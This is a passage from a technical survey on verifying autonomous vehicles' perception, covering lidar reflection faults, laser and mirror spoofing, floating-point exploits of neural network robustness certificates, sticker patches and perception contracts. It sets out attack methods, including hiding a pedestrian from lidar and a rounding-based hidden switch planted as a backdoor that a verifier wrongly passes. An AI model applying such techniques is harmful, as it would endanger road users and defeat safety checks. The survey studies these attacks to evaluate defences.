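| Four DDPG | Did not finish | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| One TD3 | The tool crashed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All twelve | | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

In the covered corridor, the verified controllers were safe in 91 per cent of runs and the unverified ones in 90 per cent, so a proof made no visible difference. The high rate for both groups suggests that the ray model is fairly accurate when nothing reflects. That is a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the surfaces are covered.

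In the uncovered corridor, safety depended more on the training algorithm than on the proof. The TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs and the DDPG controllers in 22 of 60. Two controllers with complete proofs crashed in 18 of their 20 runs. Their need for the thinner slices during verification had been a warning sign. In simulation, small changes in the starting position drastically changed the path of one of them.

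### A ray that never comes back

The crashes began when laser light did not return to the sensor. A ray that hits a metal surface at an angle can bounce away as if from a mirror. The lidar then reports that nothing is there, so a solid wall appears to have a gap in it. In the simulated corridors where the networks were trained, a reading of 5 metres always meant open space. One of the scans that led to a crash in the uncovered corridor had several such gaps. Some faults still occurred when the surfaces were covered, and these caused the crashes in the covered corridor.

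To confirm the cause, the researchers removed five rays at random around the corner in simulation. The four controllers they tested were safe in 24, 51, 75 and 83 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 0, 40, 90 and 90 per cent of runs respectively in the real uncovered corridor. They then tried to train a network that could withstand the missing rays, but neither training algorithm produced one.

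A bound on the size of the error would not help here. If a wall 0.75 metres away reads as 5 metres, the error is 4.25 metres, and a bound that large would allow almost any scan. If the proof instead assumed that at most five rays are missing, without specifying which rays, it would have to consider all 20,349 ways to choose five rays out of 21 in every round. The existing proofs took hours per slice with an average of only one to three cases.

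### Learning where the rays disappear

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, use the recordings from these trials to learn which rays fail at which positions. They call such faults adversarial noise, although there is no adversary. The term refers to large errors that appear and disappear abruptly as the car moves. Errors that change gradually, such as blur in a camera image, are benign noise. (Their formal definition does not quite capture this, because any error of limited size meets the condition for benign noise.)

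The noise model is a classifier network that labels each ray as intact or missing, given the car's position and heading and the ideal scan. An intact ray keeps its ideal reading, and a missing one becomes 5 metres. A network that generated the readings directly would be less suitable because its continuous output would include every value between 0.75 and 5 metres, and the proof would have to cover scans that never occur.

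A second network, the denoiser, turns the faulty scan back into a clean one and passes it to one of the original controllers. Waite and colleagues proved that, with the denoiser, the car gets round the first right-hand turn from any starting position in the same 20-centimetre range. The proof covers only one initial heading and one initial distance to the wall ahead.

The proof needed 8,236 slices, most of them about 0.025 millimetres wide. Each slice took three hours on average, for a total of 2.8 years of processor time, compared with about 90 hours for the same controller in 2019. Much of the extra time comes from the proof being conservative. If the classifier might label a ray either way within a slice, the proof has to follow both cases, although the model gives only one answer at any exact position. Slices averaged almost seven cases each.

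In another respect, the proof is not conservative enough. It covers only the one pattern of missing rays that the model allows for each state of the car. The classifier used in the proof reproduced the whole pattern in 87 per cent of the recorded scans, all of which it had trained on. With only 115 recorded runs, the researchers kept none for testing. For some scans, the steering angle differed from the real one by the full 30 degrees.

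They also compared crash rates in simulation with those on the real car, without the denoiser. Most were fairly close, but one controller was safe in 88 per cent of simulated runs and only 40 per cent of real ones, a gap too large to be chance even with ten real runs. They did not test the denoiser on the physical car. They write that all twelve original controllers had passed verification, whereas the 2019 results list seven.

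### From an accident to an attack

The crashes show that the sensor assumption can fail in an ordinary corridor, and that a car with a complete proof can then hit the wall. They don't show how often an attack would succeed. The reflective surfaces happened to be there, whereas an attacker could choose a corner where the controller is vulnerable and act when the car is close. But an attacker might find it hard to remove the right rays, and a full-size vehicle usually has more rays and other kinds of sensors.

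The learned noise model also gives no guarantee against an attacker. It describes the reflections in one corridor, so a reflective panel in a new place would produce a pattern that the proof does not cover.

An attacker can use mirrors to cause the same fault deliberately. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) analyses how mirrors can add objects to a lidar scan or remove them, without any electronics. An object disappears if the laser light bounces away from the sensor, as in the corridor. But if the light reaches something else and returns by the same route, the lidar treats the whole path as a straight line and reports a phantom object. In an example from *MirrorGuard* (2026), a car turning past a roadside mirror brakes for a phantom copy of itself. The materials for such an attack cost tens of dollars. The defence in *MirrorGuard* uses the mirror's geometry to remove the phantom points. A mirror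 is opaque, so a point that appears behind it cannot be a direct reading.

### How far a laser can reach

Lidar spoofing uses a laser to overwrite the sensor's own light, which can add objects to a scan or hide them. Early demonstrations added between 10 and 200 false points to a scan. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, added more than 6,000. They tested nine lidar models and could make a chosen shape appear in the scans of only one, the older VLP-16. Many newer models randomise the timing of their pulses or mark each pulse to distinguish it from other light. An attacker could still hide objects from newer models, though marked pulses made this much harder.

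The most realistic measurements come from Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They aimed a roadside laser at a car approaching at up to 60 km/h from 110 metres away, and tried to hide a pedestrian standing near the lane. Their tests used two newer lidars, the second of which marks its pulses. At 60 km/h, software detected the pedestrian at these rates:

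| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 94% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 53% | 13% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 4% | 49% | 50% |

The researchers give 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. The attack on the Horizon hid the pedestrian until the car was almost too close to stop in time. The attack on the AT128 had no visible effect between 20 and 30 metres, where the software missed the pedestrian half the time even without the attack.

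The attack requires equipment that can automatically find and follow a moving lidar. If the lidar marks its pulses, the attacker also needs some knowledge of how that lidar model scans. The tests assumed a straight, flat road and a known lidar height.

The fast runs measured only detection. In a separate test, the researchers attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system, and it crashed into a mock car. According to Sato and colleagues, that vehicle was moving at 5 km/h, at night on a private road, to avoid damage. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, adds that a hidden object can cause a collision only if the attack continues without a break at close range and the vehicle relies mainly on its lidar when it combines its sensors.

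### Checking the lidar against a map

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) designed a safety filter for vehicles whose lidar and other sensors may both be under attack, in *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems*. They assume the attacker can falsify the readings of some of the other sensors by any amount, as long as the rest can still determine the vehicle's state. The attacker can add false points to the lidar scan only within a sector 8 degrees wide. They also assume the vehicle has a correct map of its surroundings.

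The software computes a separate position estimate from each suitable group of sensors. For each estimate, it uses the map to predict what the lidar should measure from that position, and it rejects the estimate if the prediction doesn't fit the real scan. If the scan appears corrupted, the software leaves out one sector at a time until the rest matches the map. Finally, it looks for one command that is close to what the normal controller would give for every remaining estimate.

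The safety proof uses a barrier certificate, a probabilistic relative of the control barrier function. It assigns each state a number B that measures danger. B is at most γ at the start and at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value rises by at most c per step. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

γ + cT

because a quantity with a small average can't often be large. With γ = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the bound is 11 per cent after 1,000 steps. After 9,900 steps it reaches 100 per cent and guarantees nothing.

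As printed, the conditions for computing B contradict each other. They require B to be at most γ throughout the safe set and at least 1 outside it, but B is a polynomial, so its value cannot change abruptly at the border. The usual remedy is to require B to be at most γ only in a smaller set of starting states. The theorem also assumes that the software finds a match between the scan and the map at every step.

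Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated delivery drone with a lidar and two inertial navigation units, which track position by measuring motion. In one test, the attacker shifted the first unit's position by 20 metres. In another, the attacker also added a false obstacle to the lidar scan. The filter rejected the first unit and kept the second in both tests, and it removed the false obstacle. The drone reached its destination without hitting anything, while a drone with an ordinary controller entered the unsafe area. That controller used only the first unit, so the comparison shows that the attack was dangerous but not that this defence is better than others.

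### Wider attacks, and attacks on the matching

The 8-degree limit is too narrow for more recent attacks, though it was reasonable in 2022, a year after *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) assumed at most 200 false points within 10 degrees. In stationary tests for the 2025 study, Sato and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the points across 60 degrees on the AT128, and 78 per cent across 30 degrees on another lidar with marked pulses. The limit is also too narrow for the accidental faults in the corridor, because the racing car's 21 rays were 11.5 degrees apart and an 8-degree sector contains at most one of them.

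If the filter left out a wider sector, the rest of the scan might still be enough to locate the drone, but a pedestrian in that sector would be missing from both the scan and the map. The 2022 design covers only fixed obstacles on the map, and the researchers leave moving ones to future work. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) covers both hidden and false objects by using more than one lidar, on the assumption that a spoofer can reach only one of them.

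Newer attacks target the matching step. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of more than 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in three popular lidar localisation methods on real ground vehicles. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extends the attack to city streets and indoor spaces, where the many distinctive features had often defeated earlier attempts. These results make the 2022 theorem's assumptions less likely to hold, but they don't refute the theorem, which assumes a narrower attack.

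One response is to recover the scan after an attack. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) notes that a jammed scan is close to random noise and that the scene cannot be rebuilt from its points, so it uses the full light signal that the sensor receives. Nagata and colleagues propose a defence that needs no new hardware. It compares the position computed from the lidar with dead reckoning, which adds up the vehicle's measured motion from a known starting point. This reverses the 2022 method, which used the lidar and the map to decide which inertial unit to trust. Dead reckoning does not depend on the laser, but its errors accumulate, so it can probably replace the lidar only for a short time.

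## Image networks certified as robust: rounding errors and perturbations outside the bound

The racing car's network took in 21 distances, while a network that processes camera images takes in thousands of pixel values. Small changes to many of these values, often too slight for a person to notice, can together change the network's answer. Researchers call an image altered in this way an adversarial example.

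A robustness certificate rules out adversarial examples near one particular image. If x is the image and f(x) the class that the network gives it, the certificate guarantees

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The images x′ that satisfy the condition form the ε-ball around x. Its shape depends on how we measure a change. Under the maximum norm, every pixel may change by up to ε. Under the Euclidean norm, the squares of the changes may add up to at most ε². MNIST, a standard data set of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 pixels, whose values we can scale to between 0 and 1. A Euclidean bound of 0.3 then lets an attacker change one pixel by 0.3, or all 784 pixels by about 0.011 each.

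### A network small enough to check by hand

The ball contains far too many images to test one by one, so network verification computes bounds that hold for all of them. Take a network with two pixels, a and b, as its input:

```
h₁ = max(0, a + b)
h₂ = max(0, a − b)
score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5
```

Most of the networks below use the function max(0, ·), called a ReLU. Suppose a positive score means "vehicle". For a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the score is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3.

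If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, a lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.3 and 0.5. Then h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. The lowest score these ranges allow is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the interval method cannot certify the image.

But the image is robust. In this ball, a − b is never negative, so the score simplifies to 2b − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. The interval bound is loose because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs a = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which needs a = 0.7. The method can certify only changes below 0.075 per pixel, half the true limit of 0.15. In a deep network, the looseness can grow at each layer.

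An incomplete verifier, such as the interval method, may fail to certify a robust image. A complete verifier either proves robustness or returns a counterexample. It can do this by splitting each ReLU into two cases, zero or positive, because the network is linear once every case is fixed. The number of combinations can double with each ReLU, and no known method is fast on every network.

Randomized smoothing gives a probabilistic certificate. The software adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most frequent class. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation σ, that the winning class has probability at least p_A, and that every other class has probability at most p_B. The vote then stays the same within a Euclidean distance of

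R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The guarantee covers the vote and not the underlying network. Since the software estimates the probabilities from a limited number of copies, it also holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9 per cent. For a classifier that is just a weighted sum, by contrast, a simple formula gives the exact distance to the nearest image with a different answer.

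### Real numbers and rounded ones

All these arguments use real numbers, but computers store most numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of a ReLU. With real numbers, the function never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

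The order of operations also affects the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because 10²⁰ + 2020 rounds to 10²⁰. If the computer subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first, it gets 2020.

In the two-pixel network, lowering b by almost 0.15 leaves the score just above zero. A rounding error could then make the score negative, changing the network's answer for an input inside a ball that a correct proof covers.

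Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases with MIPVerify, a complete verifier, and networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They first dimmed a test image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then took the lowest-scoring image in the ball and added random changes of about 10⁻⁷ until the network, when run, gave a different answer.

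They tried this on 32 images from each data set, with five implementations of the same network, and contradicted the verifier in 82 of 320 cases. They succeeded in 32 of 64 cases with one fast implementation, which makes larger rounding errors, and in 8 to 18 of 64 with each of the others. A certificate is therefore incomplete if it doesn't specify how the computer will add up the numbers.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found violations around unaltered MNIST test images. They moved each image towards another class in tiny steps until the label changed, then checked whether the verifier certified that distance as safe.

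| Method of certification | Network | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN, an incomplete verifier | One hidden neuron, tells 0 from 1 | 53 of 2,078 images (2.6%) |
| Mixed-integer programming | 100 hidden neurons, ten digits | 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.8%) |
| Randomized smoothing, 100 noisy copies | 100 hidden neurons, tells 0 from 1 | up to 220 of 1,042 images (21.1%) |

Rounding probably doesn't explain most of the last figure. With 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100, the rate at the same noise level fell to 4.8 per cent. The result of a 100-copy vote varies randomly, and the researchers tried 1,000 altered versions of each image, so some would change the result by chance. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these failures from the ones that the method's stated confidence allows.

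They also measured distances in ordinary floating point, which can make a change look slightly smaller than it is. For linear classifiers, they repeated the count with a guaranteed upper bound on the distance, and the highest success rate fell from 23 per cent to 0.16 per cent. They did not repeat the count for the neural networks.

### Would a vehicle notice?

In one of the linear examples, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful change measured 333.6087764918924. This violation is of practically no use to an attacker working through a camera, because anyone who can change an image by that much can almost certainly change it by slightly more, and no certificate covers the larger change.

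Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this more directly. An ordinary camera image stores each pixel as one of 256 levels, so different values are at least 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. Murray attacked three normally trained networks with only such images at the usual perturbation bounds and found no violation of any certificate. When pixels could take any 32-bit value, Murray found violations, but only for certificates with radii between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶.

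The search was not exhaustive, and the result depends on the number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found violations at radii of up to 0.009, a little more than two brightness levels in a single pixel. Manino and colleagues note that specialised chips may favour 16-bit or even 8-bit formats.

### When the attacker supplies the network

Rounding becomes a serious weakness if the attacker can choose the network's weights. This could happen when a manufacturer buys a network from a supplier and uses a verifier to decide whether to accept it.

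Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network, then subtracted the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes almost exactly cancel. But near a million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes most of the fine detail in the signal before the subtraction. The altered network classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 98.40 per cent before. A certifier that had been formally verified, but only for real arithmetic, certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as robust. For 24 of them, Murray found another ordinary 8-bit image within the bound that the network classified differently. Similar changes to networks for clothing images and CIFAR-10 produced false certificates for at least 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of the certified images, respectively.

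In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built a network with a hidden switch. One neuron adds a huge number ω, its negative and 1. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last and gets 1. If the verifier's solver adds the numbers in another order, it can lose the 1 to rounding and get 0, and so analyse a network whose switch is always off. MIPVerify wrongly passed this network in every configuration the researchers tried, with three different solvers. Weights as large as ω would look suspicious, so they also spread ω over 20 or 50 layers as a product of ordinary-looking weights, and the attack still nearly always worked.

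They then attached the switch to a normal MNIST classifier as a backdoor. It turns on when the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, which never happens in the data set. The attacker needs access to the network only once, before verification, and can then trigger the backdoor through the camera. Zombori and colleagues propose making tiny changes to the weights, which defeats this attack, but they expect other attacks to exist. Murray notes that attackers can also plant backdoors that respond to the computer instead of the image, for example to the order in which it adds numbers.

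Rounding errors can also cause incomplete verifiers to produce false certifications. CROWN, a predecessor of β-CROWN, did not certify any of Jia and Rinard's dimmed MNIST images, because its bounds were loose enough to cover the rounding error. But when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves, CROWN also produced a false certification.

### Repairs and what they cost

The easiest repair is to claim a slightly smaller robustness radius than the verifier certifies, such as 0.0999 instead of 0.1. Jia and Rinard reject this, as do Jin and colleagues, because nothing guarantees that the rounding error will stay within a margin chosen in advance. An attack on one specially built linear classifier still succeeded after the researchers had reduced the radius by 0.1.

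Outward rounding is more reliable. The software replaces each number with an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. One third, for instance, becomes an interval from 0.33…33 to 0.33…34. The final interval is then certain to contain the true result, and the certifier reports the lower end of the interval for the radius. With this change, none of the attacks by Jin and colleagues on random linear classifiers succeeded.

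That protects the certifier's own arithmetic, but the running network rounds too. Murray's method covers both. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, chosen so that a change of Euclidean length ε can reduce the winning class's lead over another class by at most Lε. In real arithmetic, the certificate requires that

lead > Lε

The two-pixel network has L = 2, so its score of 0.3 certifies any change shorter than 0.15. Murray's condition for a real computer is

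lead > Lε + E

where E bounds the total effect of rounding, both on the given image and on every other image in the ball. A designer can make E smaller before deployment by running the network in a more precise format and measuring part of the error.

Murray compared this method with ERAN, an earlier verifier that also accounts for rounding. The table gives the percentage of test images that were both certified and correctly classified, for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic.

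| Data set | Lipschitz method, rounding ignored | Lipschitz method, rounding covered | ERAN, rounding ignored | ERAN, rounding mostly covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 71.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0.7 |

The Lipschitz method took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while ERAN took 92 to 547 on a graphics processor. The comparison probably favours the Lipschitz method, because the networks had been trained to suit it. A computer has checked the underlying theorems, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. Neither tool certified any images in 16-bit arithmetic.

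Another repair is to verify the program that will actually run. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11 per cent, incorrect verdicts on 3 per cent and no verdict on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The largest networks had 170,000 parameters, and the tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

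Jia and Rinard also suggest changing the network. If its weights and intermediate values are all multiples of fixed, sufficiently large steps, the computer can remove the error by rounding each result to the nearest multiple, so the verifier's results match the running network's exactly. This restricts which networks a designer can use, and in 2020 researchers knew much less about training such networks to be robust.

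### Noise and light on the taxiway

Even with perfect arithmetic, the ε-ball may not contain the changes that occur on a road or runway. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues examined an Airbus prototype that sorts 32 × 32 greyscale images into aircraft, vehicles, people and empty scenes. It has about 8,000 ReLUs and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly.

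The researchers tested these 1,145 images under three kinds of change: independent noise in every pixel, a uniform shift in brightness, and a change in contrast. They wrote the brightness shift as one extra input that the network adds to every pixel, so an ordinary verifier could handle it. They allowed up to 80 hours per image, and the noise and brightness tests finished within that limit for 1,097 images.

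| Largest change (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Images proved robust |
|---|---|
| Brightness shift of 0.5 | 958 of 1,097 (87%) |
| Noise of 0.05 per pixel | 235 of 1,097 (21%) |
| Noise of 0.1 per pixel | 14 of 1,097 (1%) |
| Contrast change of 50% | 839 of 1,145 (73%) |

At a noise level of 0.05, the verifier found counterexamples for 325 images and could not settle the others.

The noise ball of 0.05 includes a uniform brightness shift of 0.05, so any image that is robust to the noise is also robust to the shift. Elboher and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the network resists brightness changes better than noise, but at equal size it could not have done worse. The size of the gap is still informative, because it shows that most failures need a pattern and not just a change in brightness.

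These proofs cover light that changes by the same amount across the whole image, but not a shadow over half of it, a low sun or a headlamp. A designer can add such changes to the verification only after describing each one mathematically.

### Stickers and projected images

A sticker breaks the bound differently, by changing a few pixels a lot. A black patch of 5 × 5 pixels covers about 2 per cent of a 32 × 32 image. On a white surface it changes each of those pixels by 1, which is 20 times the noise bound of 0.05. The Euclidean length of the whole change is 5, far beyond the radius of 0.3 that Murray used for MNIST. A projector can also change part of a scene by more than ε. As with the racing car's missing lidar rays, a bound large enough to cover such a change would allow almost any input.

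A certificate against patches therefore limits where the image changes instead of how much each pixel changes. One method is voting. For example, the software can cut a 32-pixel-wide image into 32 vertical strips, each 4 pixels wide, with one starting at each column and wrapping around at the edge. It classifies each strip separately and returns the class with the most votes. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips. At worst, all 8 votes move from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 16. If the winner leads by more than 16 votes, no patch of that width can change the answer, whatever is printed on it.

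As with voting between sensors, the guarantee holds only if the attacker controls few enough inputs, and here that number depends on the size of the patch. A patch 12 pixels wide touches 15 strips, so an image can be certified only if the vote is unanimous. At 13 pixels, no image can be certified. Two patches in different places can touch twice as many strips as one. The defence can also reduce accuracy, because each vote uses only an eighth of the image.

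On a moving vehicle, a sticker's size in pixels is hard to guarantee. With a typical lens, a sticker half a metre wide might appear 10 pixels wide at a distance of 50 metres and 50 pixels wide at 10 metres. A certificate that applies from far away can therefore stop applying as the vehicle approaches. The designer would have to assume a largest physical size and a shortest distance, but an attacker can print a larger sticker than that.

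### A certified answer can be wrong

A certificate guarantees that small changes to an image will not change the network's answer, but the answer may still be wrong. On CIFAR-10, Murray's real-arithmetic check certified 46.1 per cent of the test images, but only 36.0 per cent were both certified and correctly classified. More than a fifth of the certificates were therefore for wrong answers. If a network mistakes a person for an empty runway and that answer is certified, small changes to the image will not correct the mistake.

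Zombori and colleagues avoid this by requiring the network to assign the true label to every image in the ball. Elboher and colleagues verify only images that the network classified correctly. Both approaches require the true label, which is known for a test set but not for a new image on the runway.

Certificates for test images also don't extend to the images the vehicle will record. Murray's check is fast enough to run on each new image, but the vehicle needs a safe response whenever the check fails, and an attacker could make it fail repeatedly. With randomized smoothing, each image separately carries a small chance of a false certificate, so the chance of at least one grows over a drive.

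One wrong label does not necessarily cause an accident, because the vehicle may correct it from the next few images. A series of answers can also be unsafe even if each one is sensible on its own, as when the ACAS Xu networks steered aircraft into near collisions. To prove that the vehicle is safe, a designer needs to know which answers the network could give for every image the camera might record from each position. Moving the camera by a metre can change many pixels by more than 0.05, so the next image will often lie outside the ball around the last one.

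## Camera-guided vehicles with error bounds learned from data

A proof about a camera-guided vehicle has to cover every image the camera might deliver, and nobody can write down that set. An image depends on the vehicle's position, the sun, the weather, dirt on the lens and anything else in view. The racing car's proof could use a simple formula for the distance from the lidar to a wall, but there is no comparable formula for calculating the pixels of a runway photograph from an aircraft's position.

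Researchers therefore leave the images out of the proof. They treat the camera and the software that interprets its images as a single perception module, whose output is a few numbers such as height and distance. They run the module on many images for which they know the correct numbers and use the results to bound its error. Then they prove that the vehicle is safe as long as the error stays within the bound.

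### Perception contracts

For each true state x, a perception contract gives the set M(x) of values that the perception module may output. Suppose a module estimates the distance to a runway, and the contract allows an error of 5 per cent plus 1 metre. The module may then output 949 to 1,051 metres when the true distance is 1,000 metres, and 94 to 106 metres when it is 100 metres.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of a contract:

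- Conformance: in every state and every environment within a stated range, the module's output lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the vehicle stays safe even if the module may report any value in M(x), however unfavourable.

Together, correctness and conformance imply that the real vehicle is safe, because the correctness proof covers everything the real module can do. The division is also practical, because ordinary reachability analysis can establish correctness without dealing with images, and engineers can test the module's conformance on its own, without the equations of motion.

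The two conditions trade off against each other. Any module conforms to a contract that allows every output, but that contract is useless for proving safety. A very narrow contract makes the proof easy, but the real module will violate it.

### Landing by camera

Li and colleagues applied the method to an automatic landing system that they developed with industrial partners. The simulated aircraft starts at a height of 120 metres, 2.3 km from the touchdown point, and descends at 3 degrees. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and orientation. To be safe, the aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. The environment has two variables, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

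Their algorithm searches for a contract and a range of lighting conditions that work together:

1. Pick random states and lighting conditions, render an image for each, and record the module's output.
2. Fit a function that predicts the typical output in each state. This is the centre of M(x).
3. Fit a second function for the radius of M(x), large enough to include a chosen share of the samples.
4. Compute every state the aircraft could reach if the module reported any value the contract allows.
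5. If all these states are inside the boxes, stop. If only some are, split the set of starting positions, discard the lighting conditions in which the module is least accurate, and fit a new contract. If at some moment all of them are outside, report a counterexample.

After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a contract strong enough to prove safety from a block of starting positions 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high. Li and colleagues then simulated 30 landings in the remaining lighting conditions, and all were safe. Eight of ten landings in the discarded conditions left the boxes. For a larger block, 30 metres long and 40 metres high, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from it failed.

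Most of the discarded conditions were very dark or very bright, but one group had almost normal ambient light. In that group, the sun was at about 14 to 23 degrees to the runway, and glare hid the points the network had to detect. The same sun angles caused no trouble in dimmer ambient light, because the sun made up for the missing light. An engineer choosing test conditions by hand could easily have missed this combination.

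The researchers also tested the method on a simulated drone flying through a series of gates in varying fog and light. All 20 flights in the accepted conditions were safe, and 19 of the 20 flights in the discarded conditions were unsafe.

### How many images are enough?

The samples show how often the module conformed in the test, but the proof needs to know how often it conforms in general. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, connects the two. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate is no more than g below the observed rate if the number of samples is at least

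n = ln(1/δ) / (2g²)

For g = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this gives 6.91/0.0002, or about 34,500 samples. Li and colleagues used 40,000. Increasing the confidence by reducing δ to one in a million only doubles the required number of samples, but increasing the precision by reducing the gap g to 0.001 raises it to 3.45 million.

The researchers aimed for a true conformance rate of 90 per cent, and their final contract contained 92.4 per cent of the samples. For the drone, whose vision system was more easily disturbed, they aimed for only 70 per cent. The safety theorem, however, requires every reading to conform. In 30 simulated landings, 410 of about 30,000 readings fell outside the contract, so the proof's premise failed about 14 times in an ordinary landing. The aircraft probably stayed safe because occasional bad readings hardly change its path, but the proof doesn't cover that.

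Hoeffding's inequality also applies only if the designer fixes the contract before drawing the samples. Li and colleagues fitted the contract to the same samples they used to measure its conformance, which tends to inflate the measured rate. The effect is probably small with 40,000 samples and simple functions, and the rate in the simulated landings was even higher, at 98.6 per cent. Measuring conformance on a separate test set would avoid this bias.

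### Contracts in reverse

In flight, the software has the module's reading but not the true state, so it can't look up M(x). *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) describes an inverse contract that takes a reading and the vehicle's own state and returns a region that should contain the true value.

They tested it on a real quadcopter that had to find and land on a pad with a printed marker. A laboratory motion-capture system tracked the quadcopter, and an onboard camera measured the pad's position relative to it. The two were not synchronised, so the pad's estimated position was often wrong while the quadcopter was moving. The researchers recorded 5,000 readings along varied flight paths and trained a small neural network to draw an ellipsoid around the pad's likely position. The training penalised ellipsoids that missed the true position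 or were larger than necessary.

The quadcopter had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm wide, 10 cm long and 5 cm high. If the ellipsoid was small enough to fit in the box, the quadcopter landed. Otherwise it flew to the nearest edge of the ellipsoid along its line of approach and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, while a version that treated every reading as almost exact failed in nine of ten. That version always landed after its first measurement, so some of the improvement may come from measuring again from closer up.

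Sun and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how often the ellipsoid misses, but it is probably too loose to be useful here. It includes a term that grows with the square root of the number of network parameters divided by the number of samples, and this network has about 11,000 parameters for 5,000 samples. A flight test provides better evidence, with a miss rate of about 0.2 per cent. The rate rose to 11 per cent when the researchers kept the same network and pad but lengthened the camera's buffer from one image to five, which delayed the images' arrival at the software.

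### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces an error bound without assuming anything about how the module works. To bound the largest error in a drive, for example, an engineer can proceed as follows:

1. Record N calibration drives in which the true positions are known.
2. Give each drive a score, here the largest error the module made during it.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
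4. Take the score at position (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. This is the bound.

With 99 drives and δ = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.4 metres, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that the error will stay below 0.4 metres throughout the next drive.

If the new drive comes from the same source as the 99 calibration drives, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95. This requires the drives to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them, including the new one, does not change their joint probability. The 95 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set of 99 drives can give a bound that holds somewhat less often.

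Because each score covers a whole drive, the risks of individual readings don't accumulate. An engineer could instead compute a separate bound for each moment and divide the permitted 5 per cent risk among them, but for 90 moments that would take at least 1,799 calibration drives, compared with 19 for a single score per drive.

### Different bounds in different places

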